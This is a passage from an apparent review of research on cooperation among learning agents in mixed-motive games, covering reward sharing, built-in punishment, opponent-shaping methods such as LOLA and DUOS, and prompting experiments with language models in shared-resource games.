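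McKee and colleagues didn't test why, but the way the agents learn may explain it. Firing immediately reduces an agent's reward by 1 and benefits the agent only if the target then changes its behaviour. An independent learner treats the target's policy as fixed, so it counts the immediate loss and misses the later benefit. The target has little to learn from being hit, because untrained agents fire more or less at random, whether or not it has just taken a last apple. Even if the target did learn, others would get most of the benefit. If the simulation draws groups at random, the punisher is present in only 4 out of 29 of the target's later episodes, or about 14%. Punishment is therefore another helping game, in which the punisher gives up reward and the rest of the population gains.

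This result supports the claim that mixed motives require additional skills. If an agent cared only about its lead over its target, each hit would increase that lead by 49, so it would have good reason to keep firing. In a team, each hit would lower the team's total reward by 51, and the agents would learn to stop. Being ready to fire but rarely doing so is useful only with mixed motives, and the selfish agents didn't find that policy. The evidence comes from only four selfish populations per game and one learning method.

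The altruistic populations had a different problem. Every agent wanted the reward to go to others, but someone still had to eat the apples. Only a few did, which explains the low equality scores. Kelley and Thibaut had observed something similar in two-person games, where one person's generosity often works better if the other simply accepts it. Mixed populations avoided this problem in Cleanup. Their more altruistic members did more of the cleaning and tended to start while they could still see apples to pick. But in Harvest, where nobody has to leave the orchard to work for the others, the altruistic populations collected more than the mixed ones.

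### How much self-interest a game allows

How much must agents care about each other before cooperation pays? Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure this by letting agents exchange rewards. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If Rᵢ is agent i's own reward, it ends up with

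sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

The self-interest level is the largest share s of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still benefit from cooperating. In the helping game, helping lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises its neighbour's by 3. After sharing, this changes the agent's reward by −s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 4s, which is positive when s is below 3/4, so the self-interest level is 3/4. An agent at that level gives its neighbour's reward a weight of 1/4 and its own 3/4, the same 1-to-3 ratio as the threshold for caring about a neighbour in the given and effective matrices.

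In a Markov game, Willis and colleagues had to estimate the level by training agents. They began with one selfish agent and added more until there were seven. They then lowered s step by step and looked for the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. They started from selfish policies to check that sharing rewards could get agents out of a selfish equilibrium.

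The estimates were between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. In Harvest, the total reward rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. These levels are far below the 3/4 of the helping game, and much of the difference comes from the number of agents. In a group of seven, an agent with s = 0.33 gives each other agent's reward 1/3 of the weight it gives its own, which is the threshold in the helping game. At s = 0.29 the ratio is 0.4, and at s = 0.25 it is 0.5. An agent in Harvest therefore needs to give each other agent's reward only slightly more weight than a neighbour does in the helping game, but it needs to do this for six others instead of one.

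The estimates are rough because they come from only five runs. In Cleanup, the test rejected s = 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06, using a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have been one step higher.

Changing s doesn't change the map, the actions or what the agents observe, so this experiment is close to a fair comparison between mixed motives and common interest. Harvest groups of two to four selfish agents did well in all five runs. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, and nothing grew back. The groups of seven recovered once the agents shared enough of their rewards. This is good evidence that partly opposed interests make cooperation harder.

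A shared reward didn't remove all the difficulty, though. At s = 0.14, all seven agents effectively receive the same reward, yet together they collected less than one agent could collect alone. They would all have earned more if six of them had stood in a corner while the seventh picked apples. Results were best at the self-interest level rather than with the team reward, although the differences were too small to be statistically clear. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents that keep more of their own reward may more easily tell what their actions achieved.

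Their third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows that learning agents can produce what looks like a social dilemma even when their interests don't conflict. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. Even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms, because more of them then grow and the other agents eat those too. But agents that trained together from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little, and sharing rewards didn't help. They missed the benefit of green mushrooms because it came many steps later and through other agents' actions. Agents found it only when Willis and colleagues started training with one agent and added the others gradually.

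The self-interest level measures temptation, which isn't the only obstacle to cooperation. In the stag hunt, if both hunters are after hares and one switches to the stag alone, their total payoff falls from 4 to 3. No exchange of rewards, even an equal split, makes that switch worthwhile, so the hunters need a way to switch together.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) derives a related threshold for agents that care about fairness. Each agent adds up the logarithms of the payoffs, with a weight of 1 for its own and α for each of the others'. Logarithms give more importance to losses by an agent that has little, but they require positive payoffs, so we add 2 to every payoff in the helping game. If both neighbours are helping and one stops, its payoff rises from 4 to 5 and the other's falls from 4 to 1. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium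 if α is at least log(5/4)/log(4), or about 0.16. This is about half the 1/3 needed when agents add up ordinary payoffs, but the threshold depends on how much we add to the payoffs. If we add 10 instead of 2, it is 0.28.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* lets users vary agents' rewards in the same way across 20 environments. They can train agents on their private payoffs, on a mixture that includes their partners' payoffs, or on a team reward, without changing the underlying payoffs. Its developers trained 16 algorithms in every environment with each type of reward and seven random seeds, for a total of 6,720 combinations. Comparing the rewards can help separate mixed motives from the other difficulties of teamwork, but it can't show whether mixed motives are harder than pure conflict, because there is no reward for pure conflict.

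### Meeting unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents 21 simulated worlds and about 85 tests of how agents behave with strangers. Agents can train in a world for as long as their designers like. They then play there with partners they have never met, and can't train any further.

The unfamiliar partners are agents that the researchers trained separately to behave in particular ways. In Cleanup, for example, one of them cleans only if others are cleaning. In some tests the agents being tested are a minority and have to fit in with their partners' conventions, while in others they are the majority and have to deal with a few unfamiliar partners. In a third kind of test, every player is a copy of the same agent, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

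Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that shared rewards during training. In Melting Pot's eight-player worlds based on Bach or Stravinsky and the stag hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar partners, they scored closer to an agent that acts at random. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, only prosocial versions did significantly better than random. No fixed degree of selfishness worked everywhere, and Leibo and colleagues concluded that agents would need to adjust it to the situation.

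Some agents also depended on a division of labour. In a world where agents move molecules to keep chemical reactions going, agents trained with one method did well both in training and with unfamiliar agents, but badly when the whole group was made up of copies of one agent. They had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

The agents also failed in games without mixed motives. In two cooking games where all players share the same goal, no method did better than random, even with familiar partners. In Capture the Flag, a contest between two teams, all the methods scored far below agents trained directly on the tests. These results count against the idea that only mixed motives are hard, though the games differ too much in other ways for a fair comparison. The agents never learned the task in the cooking games, whereas the prosocial agents in the stag hunt learned to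 cooperate but not how to respond to partners that wouldn't.

### Remedies for temptation, inequality and change

If agents don't learn to punish defectors, designers can build punishment in. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) first train a network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce the observer's reward. A built-in rule then fines those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones, and fines less often if earlier fines haven't reduced defection. Each fine also reduces the punisher's own reward, but the rule determines when to impose one, so the punisher can't learn to avoid this loss by not punishing.

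A public goods game shows why this works. Five agents each have 1, which they can keep or put into a pot. The pot triples and they share it equally, so an agent that contributes gets back 0.6 of its 1 and loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor δ, the non-contributor loses 4δ, so contributing is the better choice when δ is above 0.1. The cost of fining others doesn't affect this choice, because an agent pays that cost whether or not it contributes. In the experiments, agents cooperated fully when δ was at least 0.3. At 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost the punisher no more than 0.4.

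Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four sequential social dilemmas, with five runs of each. In the Coin Game, an agent gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces the other agent's reward by 2. The agents' collective reward was 24.6 with the trained network and 0.01 with an untrained one. Agents that had to learn when to use punishment as an ordinary action mostly failed to use it well. Adjusting how often to punish made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, but it let agents lose less reward against opponents that never changed their behaviour. These results are good evidence that punishment can sustain cooperation once a designer has committed the agents to it, but they don't show that agents can learn to make that commitment themselves.

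Other remedies give agents a preference for equality, which can backfire when the agents are unequal to begin with. In a version of Harvest with ten agents, Demir and colleagues gave five agents a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five 1.5. When the reward included a penalty for inequality, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. When the agents instead had a target angle of 45°, the low-reward agents fired mainly at the high-reward ones, because this narrowed the gap in rewards.

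The same thing can happen in the helping game. With the original payoffs, neighbours who care only about equality are equally content whether both help or neither does. If we double one neighbour's payoffs, they get 4 and 2 when both help but still 0 each when neither does, so they now prefer that neither helps. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each agent's recent reward with its own best and worst results so far. In their experiments, this removed the low-reward agents' incentive to attack and led to more cooperation.

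Rewards can also change over time. In one existing method, cooperating agents exchange tokens of fixed value x. In the helping game, a lone helper then gets −1 + x, so when the neighbour refuses, helping is at least as good as refusing only if x is at least 1. If all the payoffs double, x must be at least 2, although the dilemma is the same. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) instead have agents exchange the difference between their rewards. This swaps the payoffs when only one neighbour helps, so the helper gets 3 and the other gets −1. Helping is then better whatever the neighbour does, and remains better if all the payoffs double.

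Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training in four ways and ran each experiment 20 times. Their method kept cooperation close to its usual level, except for brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. The fixed tokens maintained cooperation in only one case, a version of Harvest with steadily rising rewards. But the method depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could report false differences, which could lead to unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. If every agent withholds its reports, they go back to ordinary selfish learning.

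### Designers and owners

Simulations can show that a set of incentives leads learning agents to cooperate or fail to, but not how often real systems face those incentives. The designers choose how fast apples grow back, how many agents share them and how much reward a beam takes away. Small changes can have large effects. Harvest, for example, collapses with five agents but not with four. Tang and colleagues chose fines large enough to offset the gains from defection, and Demir and colleagues chose inequalities that were visible without making training unstable. These choices are reasonable for testing a method, but they make its success weak evidence about how it would do in situations that nobody designed.

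Many of the remedies also assume that someone can change every agent's rewards. Suppose each neighbour in the helping game is a program with its own owner. Before training, each owner decides whether to reward its program for the other's gains by enough that it learns to help. The owners are then playing the helping game themselves, and each does better by leaving its program's rewards unchanged.

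A binding contract could solve this. Willis and colleagues assume that agents agree in advance to exchange a fixed share of their rewards. If the contract takes effect only when both owners sign, each expects 2 from signing and 0 from refusing, so both have a reason to sign. Agreement is harder with more owners, because some may sign while others stay out. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits to reduce overfishing. But a nation that refused would keep all of its own profits and still benefit from the others' restraint.

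## Simulations of agents that influence each other's learning

An owner who makes a program care about its neighbour's reward gives up some of the program's own reward. Opponent shaping avoids this loss because the agent pursues only its own reward, choosing its behaviour partly to influence what the other agent learns. In the helping game, an independent learner ignores the reward of 3 it gets from its neighbour's help, whereas a shaping agent can try to get that reward by making it worthwhile for the neighbour to help.

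### Anticipating the other agent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known shaping method, LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take one step along its own gradient, and tries to improve the payoff it will get after that step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs, agent 1 changes its policy in the direction

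∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is the gradient that an independent learner follows. The extra term is the product of the size of the learning step agent 1 expects agent 2 to take (η), the effect of agent 2's policy on agent 1's payoff, and the effect of agent 1's policy on agent 2's gradient. It is positive when changing agent 1's policy would steer agent 2's learning in a direction that benefits agent 1.

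If the neighbours meet only once, LOLA's extra term is zero. Agent 2's policy strongly affects agent 1's payoff, but agent 2's gradient is −1 whatever agent 1 does, so LOLA agents stop helping, just as independent learners do.

Repetition changes this because agent 1 can respond to what its neighbour did in the previous round. Suppose agent 1 helps with probability b if the neighbour refused and b + r if the neighbour helped, so that r measures how much agent 1 reciprocates. The neighbour is an independent learner that helps with probability q in every round. In the long run, agent 1 helps in a fraction b + rq of rounds, and the average payoffs are V₁ = 3q − (b + rq) and V₂ = 3(b + rq) − q. The derivative of V₂ with respect to q is 3r − 1, so the neighbour learns to help if r is above 1/3.

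| Part of agent 1's policy | Ordinary gradient | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| b, help given regardless | -1 | 0 |
| r, help given in return | -q | 3(3 − r)η |

An independent learner would lower both b and r. If r starts at 0, q starts at 1/2, and η is 0.1, a LOLA agent also lowers b, but it raises r, because the direction of change is −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4. The LOLA agent therefore learns to stop giving help unconditionally and to start returning the help it receives.

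How much help the LOLA agent returns depends on η, so the same rule can lead to reciprocity or extortion. With η = 0.2, r rises to 1, and both agents end up helping in every round and getting 2. With η = 0.1, the payoff lost by returning help outweighs the extra term once the neighbour helps often. The agents then settle at r = 1/3, where the neighbour helps in 80% of rounds and gets an average of 0, while the LOLA agent gets 2.13.

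Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.96, using agents that remembered only the previous round. Adding 2 to each payoff turns this game into the helping game with a benefit of 2 instead of 3, so each agent gets 1 per round when both help. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged 0.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents 0.94. Most LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the other agent's last action.

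They also let the two kinds of learner play each other. The next table gives the results on the same scale.

| Row agent's and column agent's payoffs | Independent | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.46, 0.72 |
| LOLA | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.96, 0.96 |

An owner choosing between independent learning and LOLA does better with LOLA, whichever the other owner chooses. The owners therefore no longer face a social dilemma, as they did when they could only make their programs more generous. An independent learner facing a LOLA agent gets less than that agent does, but much more than it would get against another independent learner.

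These results assume that each agent knows both payoff functions and the other's exact policy. In the Coin Game, where agents had to learn from samples of play, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when they also had to infer each other's policies from behaviour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

Anticipating another agent's learning, as LOLA does, also helps in pure conflict. In matching pennies, independent learners circle the equilibrium. LOLA's extra term for the row agent is −16ηx, where x is the agent's probability of playing heads minus 1/2, and this term pulls the agent back towards equal probabilities. In the repeated version, LOLA agents played the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, while independent learners that used exact gradients never did. These results count against the idea that mixed motives require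 entirely separate skills.

### When both agents try to lead

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is wrong if the other agent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The extra term in LOLA's update can also be nonzero at a stable outcome, so it can drive LOLA agents away from outcomes where independent learners would stay.

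Chicken shows how this can go wrong. If the drivers yield with probabilities p and q, the first driver's ordinary gradient is 1 − 2q and its extra term is −2(3 − 2p)η. The extra term is always negative, because insisting more often gives the other driver a stronger reason to yield. Suppose both drivers start close to 1/2. With η = 0.1, any small difference between them grows until one always yields and the other always insists. With η = 0.2, both end up always insisting, so they crash every time. Either would gain 1 by yielding, but the extra term of −1.2 outweighs this. An η above 1/6, which leads to full reciprocity in the helping game, makes permanent crashing a stable outcome in Chicken.

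### Paying the other agent to help

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gave agents a more direct way to influence each other's learning. Each agent learns a policy and a rule for rewarding other agents according to what they do. If agent 1 gives its neighbour a reward of x for helping, the neighbour's gradient in the one-shot helping game changes from −1 to x − 1. The neighbour learns to help if x is above 1, and agent 1 benefits if x is below 3. Yang and colleagues proved that two agents of this kind reach mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, even without memory of earlier rounds.

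The Escape Room game shows why agents have trouble learning to reward each other. In the two-agent version, one agent must pull a lever, which reduces its reward by 1, so that the other can leave through a door and receive 10. If the second agent gave the first a reward of 2, the first would end up with 1 and the second with 8. But if giving a reward is treated as an ordinary action, standard reinforcement learning credits it only with rewards from the same episode, while the recipient may need several episodes to learn from it. The selfish agents in Cleanup and Harvest may have stopped using their beams for the same reason.

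Yang and colleagues therefore adjust the payments in a separate step. The agents play, the recipients learn from their rewards and the payments they receive, and everyone plays again. Each payer then works out how its payments changed the recipients' policies and how those changes affected its own reward. In Cleanup, agents using this method found a nearly optimal division of labour.

The method needs a form of payment that every recipient values. The experiments also don't address a bargaining problem. Any x between 1 and 3 makes both neighbours better off than if the recipient refused, so a recipient would have a reason to hold out for more if it could.

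### Shaping without knowing how the other agent learns

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, dropped the requirement that a shaper know the other agent's policy or learning rule. Their shaper plays a long series of episodes against an independent learner that updates its policy after each batch. It remembers the whole series and tries to maximise its total reward across it. It can discover by trial and error that refusing in an early episode makes the other agent more helpful in later ones.

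The calculation has to account for how many games a learner uses in each update. If an independent learner uses 100 games at a time, one action by the shaper has only about a hundredth as much influence on the next update as it would with one game, but that update changes the learner's behaviour in all 100 games. Meulemans and colleagues add up these small effects. M-FOS, an earlier method, gives too much weight to rewards from the current episode. When Meulemans and colleagues used the M-FOS update with the same kind of network, the whole group ended in mutual defection.

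In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shapers learned to extort independent learners, even when the shapers began by always refusing to help. When two shapers that had learned to extort then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Groups with both shapers and independent learners also learned to cooperate, but agents in groups of only shapers kept refusing to help each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain that shapers in these groups never see another agent learn during a series, so they get no evidence that rewarding help would produce more of it.

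The method also worked in a simplified two-player version of Cleanup in which each player could temporarily freeze the other. Shapers got independent learners to clean more and attack less. The learners still earned more than they did with shapers trained by the competing methods. After training with both independent learners and other shapers, shapers shared the cleaning more equally with each other.

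These experiments also help explain LOLA's results. Two LOLA agents cooperated if each anticipated only a few learning steps, but got low rewards if they anticipated many. When Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy that had learned with 20 anticipated steps and trained a new independent learner against it, the policy extorted the learner, so it hadn't learned to always refuse to cooperate. Two such policies do badly together because each tries to extort the other.

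### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can play both roles. Its agents use sequence models, networks that choose each action based on everything that has happened in the episode so far. Such a network can adapt to its partner during an episode without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Training changes the parameters more slowly, over many episodes. An agent can therefore respond quickly to a partner's shaping while it slowly learns to shape partners itself.

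The agents again played the helping game with a benefit of 2, as a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. They played half their episodes against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of helping, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced.

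Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely if it did better than expected. The second trains a network to predict how a game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead, favours the actions with the highest predicted reward, and retrains the network on the resulting games. With both methods, agents learned to cooperate with each other over ten runs.

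Four sets of experiments show how this happened. In the first, an agent trained only against the fixed strategies. It learned to recognise its partner's strategy during an episode and switch to the best reply. No single reply was best against every strategy, because helping benefits the agent against some and not others. If strategies responded only to the agent's last action, with their two response probabilities chosen at random, helping would benefit the agent against one in eight of them.

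Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent's parameters no longer changed, but it still helped more when helping increased its reward, so the new agent learned to extort it. In the third set, two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other. Each agent's behaviour led the other to help more during the episode, and training strengthened this change until they cooperated. The final experiment, with the mixed group of partners, combined all these pressures from the start.

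Either of two changes to the setup led the agents to mutual defection instead of cooperation. In the first, the agents were told at the start of each episode whether they faced another learner or a fixed strategy and, if it was fixed, which one. They no longer had to infer from the partner's behaviour how to respond, so a partner had less opportunity to shape them. In the second, the agents trained only against another learner, so they had no reason to learn to adapt.

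This is good evidence for the proposed chain of causes, because Weis and colleagues tested the links both separately and together. The second change is a less clean test for the predictive method, because it also replaced the network's initial training data. A2C was also less reliable at one stage, where two extorters first moved towards cooperation but could return to mutual defection in some of the five runs.

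The fixed length of the game is another reason for caution. Agents that know which round is last gain by refusing to help in that round, so they also have no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but larger networks might learn to count the rounds.

### Why two extorters can learn to cooperate

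Two fixed extorters that return help with probability 0.6 and never help after a refusal end up refusing each other. But the extorters in these experiments learned to cooperate because, unlike fixed extorters, they respond to the incentives that the other's strategy creates.

Let a be the probability that an agent helps after the other agent has helped, and b the probability that it helps after the other has refused. Both extorters start with a = 0.6 and b = 0, and after a while neither helps. If the first raises b to 0.1 and the second doesn't change, the first helps in about 14% of rounds and the second in about 9%. The first's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.11, and the second's from 0 to 0.34. The first agent gains from helping because the second returns help often enough, and the second has the same reason to help more.

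If both follow their gradients, a and b move along a quarter of a circle,

(1 − a)² + b² = 0.16,

from a = 0.6 and b = 0 to a = 1 and b = 0.4. At that point they help each other in every round and get 2 each. They have also arrived at the generous strategy that did better than extortion in large populations.

Harsher extorters can stop learning before they cooperate fully. If both agents start with a = 0.5, b rises faster than a at first, and the difference between them shrinks to 1/3. Helping then no longer benefits the helper, so learning stops with each agent helping in about a third of rounds. The calculation includes each agent's response to the other's current strategy, but not the further advantage of rationing help to influence what the other learns next. LOLA agents that anticipate many steps give that advantage more weight, which is consistent with their failure to escape mutual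 extortion.

### Agents with incompatible bargains

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that shape each other towards cooperation all move towards the same outcome. Bach or Stravinsky has several cooperative outcomes, and LOLA's extra term, which anticipates the other agent's learning, worsens the initial disagreement by pushing each agent harder towards its own favourite. If both agents start by choosing each concert with equal probability, the row agent's ordinary gradient towards Bach is 1 and the extra term adds 3η. The column agent's ordinary gradient towards Bach is −0.5 and the extra term subtracts 3η.

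Even so, LOLA agents that train together in the repeated game usually settle on a good bargain. They either always attend Bach, always attend Stravinsky, or alternate between the two. Stastny and colleagues trained 40 pairs and then matched agents from separate runs. They also tested agents that use a version of tit-for-tat with an explicit standard of fairness. Each learns one policy that serves its standard and another that punishes defection.

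| Agents in repeated Bach or Stravinsky | Row agent's payoff | Column agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, separate runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both seek the largest total, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both seek nearly equal shares, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One seeks the largest total, the other nearly equal shares | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents lost about half their payoff when they met partners from other runs. Their scores of 1.30 and 0.70 are close to the 1.33 and 0.67 they could guarantee by choosing at random with suitable probabilities, so what they had learned about cooperating gained them almost nothing, on average, with a new partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs did cooperate, although they had the same number of actions, memory and learning rule as in this game.

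The agents in the last row get nothing because they never choose the same concert. The one that wants the largest total always chooses Bach, and the one that wants equal shares always chooses Stravinsky. They aren't punishing each other. According to the later version of the study, agents with explicit standards don't treat choosing the other concert as defection in this game. The working draft that reported these numbers suggested that punishment might explain the losses of LOLA agents. If each had learned to punish departures from its own bargain, two agents with incompatible bargains would punish each other.

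Punishment makes matters worse in a variant of the Coin Game that Stastny and colleagues designed. Two coins appear at a time. Both agents must move onto one of them together to take it, and only the agent of the matching colour can take the other. Always taking the shared coin gives the largest total but favours one agent, so an agent that cares about equality sometimes lets the disadvantaged agent take its own coin. An agent that wants the largest total can mistake this for defection and punish it, even though both are trying to be fair.

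Stastny and colleagues reduced these losses with agents that first check whether the partner is following another acceptable standard. If so, the agent draws a new standard at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards it accepts. Two such agents that accept the same two standards would need two draws on average to agree. But as in their announcement protocol, a flexible agent gives way to a partner that insists on one standard.

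The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma shows that learning to reciprocate isn't always enough for agents to cooperate with strangers in mixed-motive games. The results don't show that opposed interests alone cause the loss, because agents trained in separate runs could also fail to match in a pure coordination game.

### Other games, more agents and unequal power

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the widest recent comparison of shaping methods in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Before running their tournament, they checked whether they could reproduce each method's published results. They succeeded for M-FOS, while SHAPER fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma. They could not reproduce the results of two newer methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, so they left both out. They reproduced another method's results only with its released code,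 not with the formula in its paper.

Lee and colleagues also introduced DUOS, a method that uses trial and error to find a learning rule that needs only an agent's own payoffs and what it observes during play. After 50 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS had led an independent learner to cooperate in 93% of rounds, while DUOS itself cooperated in only 16%. When the researchers replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in just 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. Two DUOS agents cooperated in almost all of their final rounds, and pairs from separate training runs did about as well.

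The next table shows how four methods did in the tournament. In each game, the best entrant scores 1 and the worst 0.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Independent learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

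Independent learners did worse than these shapers in every game except Chicken, where they did better than all three. SHAPER and M-FOS refused to yield there, and crashed when their opponents didn't yield either. Lee and colleagues suggest that both had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against independent learners. A version of the method from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also scored close to zero in Chicken. These reversals support the claim that mixed motives make cooperation a more general problem, since being good at getting help in the prisoner's dilemma can hurt an agent when two agents must decide who gives way. DUOS's first place overall is weaker evidence, because its developers ran the tournament and the methods had access to different amounts of information.

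All five tournament games have two players. With more agents, one shaper has less influence. In the public goods game with five agents, contributing 1 lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.4 and gives each of the others 0.6. Suppose one of the others contributes the average of what the rest gave in the previous round. It responds to an extra contribution of 1 by adding 1/4, which returns only 0.15 to the first contributor. With two such agents, the contributor breaks even over later rounds because they also respond to each other. It gains only with three or more. Any one of these agents could also stop reciprocating and rely on the others to do it.

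*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as suitable for more than two agents, continuous actions and partly hidden information. This makes it worth testing further, but the failed reproduction by Lee and colleagues makes its reliability uncertain. Other methods also have problems in richer games. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method that influences what other agents believe. It reports better behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games but much greater sensitivity to technical settings in games with hidden roles. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

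Most of these experiments also give the agents equal power. If a neighbour gains nothing from being helped, its gradient is −1 however much help it gets in return, so LOLA's extra term is zero. Payments or threats might still get it to cooperate, but a stronger agent could also use them to extort a weaker one, and the experiments with equal agents don't show which would happen.

Owners may also face a harder choice of learning method than the one between LOLA and independent learning. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) argues that the methods themselves should form an equilibrium, so that no owner gains by replacing its program's learning rule, and that the result should be good by some measure of the agents' joint welfare. It points out that LOLA and similar methods guarantee neither. Foerster and colleagues found no gain from a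 rule that anticipated LOLA's updates, but left open whether a wider search would find a way to exploit LOLA.

Clifton and Riché's own agents try to maximise an agreed measure of welfare and punish departures from it for a limited time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate. When one was paired with an independent learner, it punished that learner, and both ended up defecting. Clifton and Riché prove that neither agent's owner gains by switching to a different learning rule, but the proof assumes that each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed rule. It also assumes that the owners have already agreed on a measure of welfare, and in a game like Bach or Stravinsky each would prefer a different one.

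## Experiments with language models

The agents in most simulations start from random policies and know nothing about people. Large language models are programs that learn to continue text, and the text they learn from includes many examples of people keeping promises, sharing and disapproving of cheats. They might therefore cooperate in the helping game without first discovering reciprocity by trial and error. If they did so reliably, agents built on them would avoid much of the difficulty of mixed motives.

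In prompting experiments, researchers describe a game to a trained model and record its choices. The model can react to what happens during play, but its parameters stay fixed, so these experiments measure the habits it already has. In training experiments, the model plays many games and the rewards change its parameters. Only training experiments can show whether cooperative habits survive when an owner rewards the model for its own payoff.

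### Habits before training

An early prompting experiment, GovSim (2024), gave groups of models a shared resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adapted it for three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four agents drew on a common stock for eight periods. In one version, each agent also had a reserve of 50 that shrank by 20 per period, and it left the game permanently if the reserve ran out. To survive, it had to draw at least 13.75 per period on average. Between 22% and 32% of the agents, depending on the model, drew too little and ran out. When asked afterwards how they would respond to different levels of use by the others, no agent in any version chose always to take the maximum.

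Their restraint benefited nobody, because the program always gave agents the full amount they asked for and the size of the stock never affected anyone's payoff. The game therefore contained no dilemma, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the models followed the story in the prompt instead of the actual payoffs. But the prompt presented the stock as shared, so some restraint was reasonable given what the agents knew. Restraint also depended on whether more periods remained. Claude agents without a reserve drew 17.7 units more in the last period than their average in the middle of the game. The experiment is good evidence of a habit of restraint, but it can't show whether current models manage a real commons better than the models of 2024 did.

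Not all language models tend to cooperate. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) compared eight models in a test where less cooperation earned a better score, presumably because helping didn't benefit the helper. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 54% and o4-mini 2%. The other five, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, never cooperated.

Models that reason at length before answering may more easily lose the habit of cooperating. *SODE* (2026), which presents a framework for analysing models in social dilemmas, reports that models trained to follow instructions often complied in ways that others could exploit, while reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains that undermined stable cooperation. Downes and colleagues propose that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward. If so, models that reason better would refuse to help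 in the one-shot helping game but might help when repetition makes helping worthwhile.

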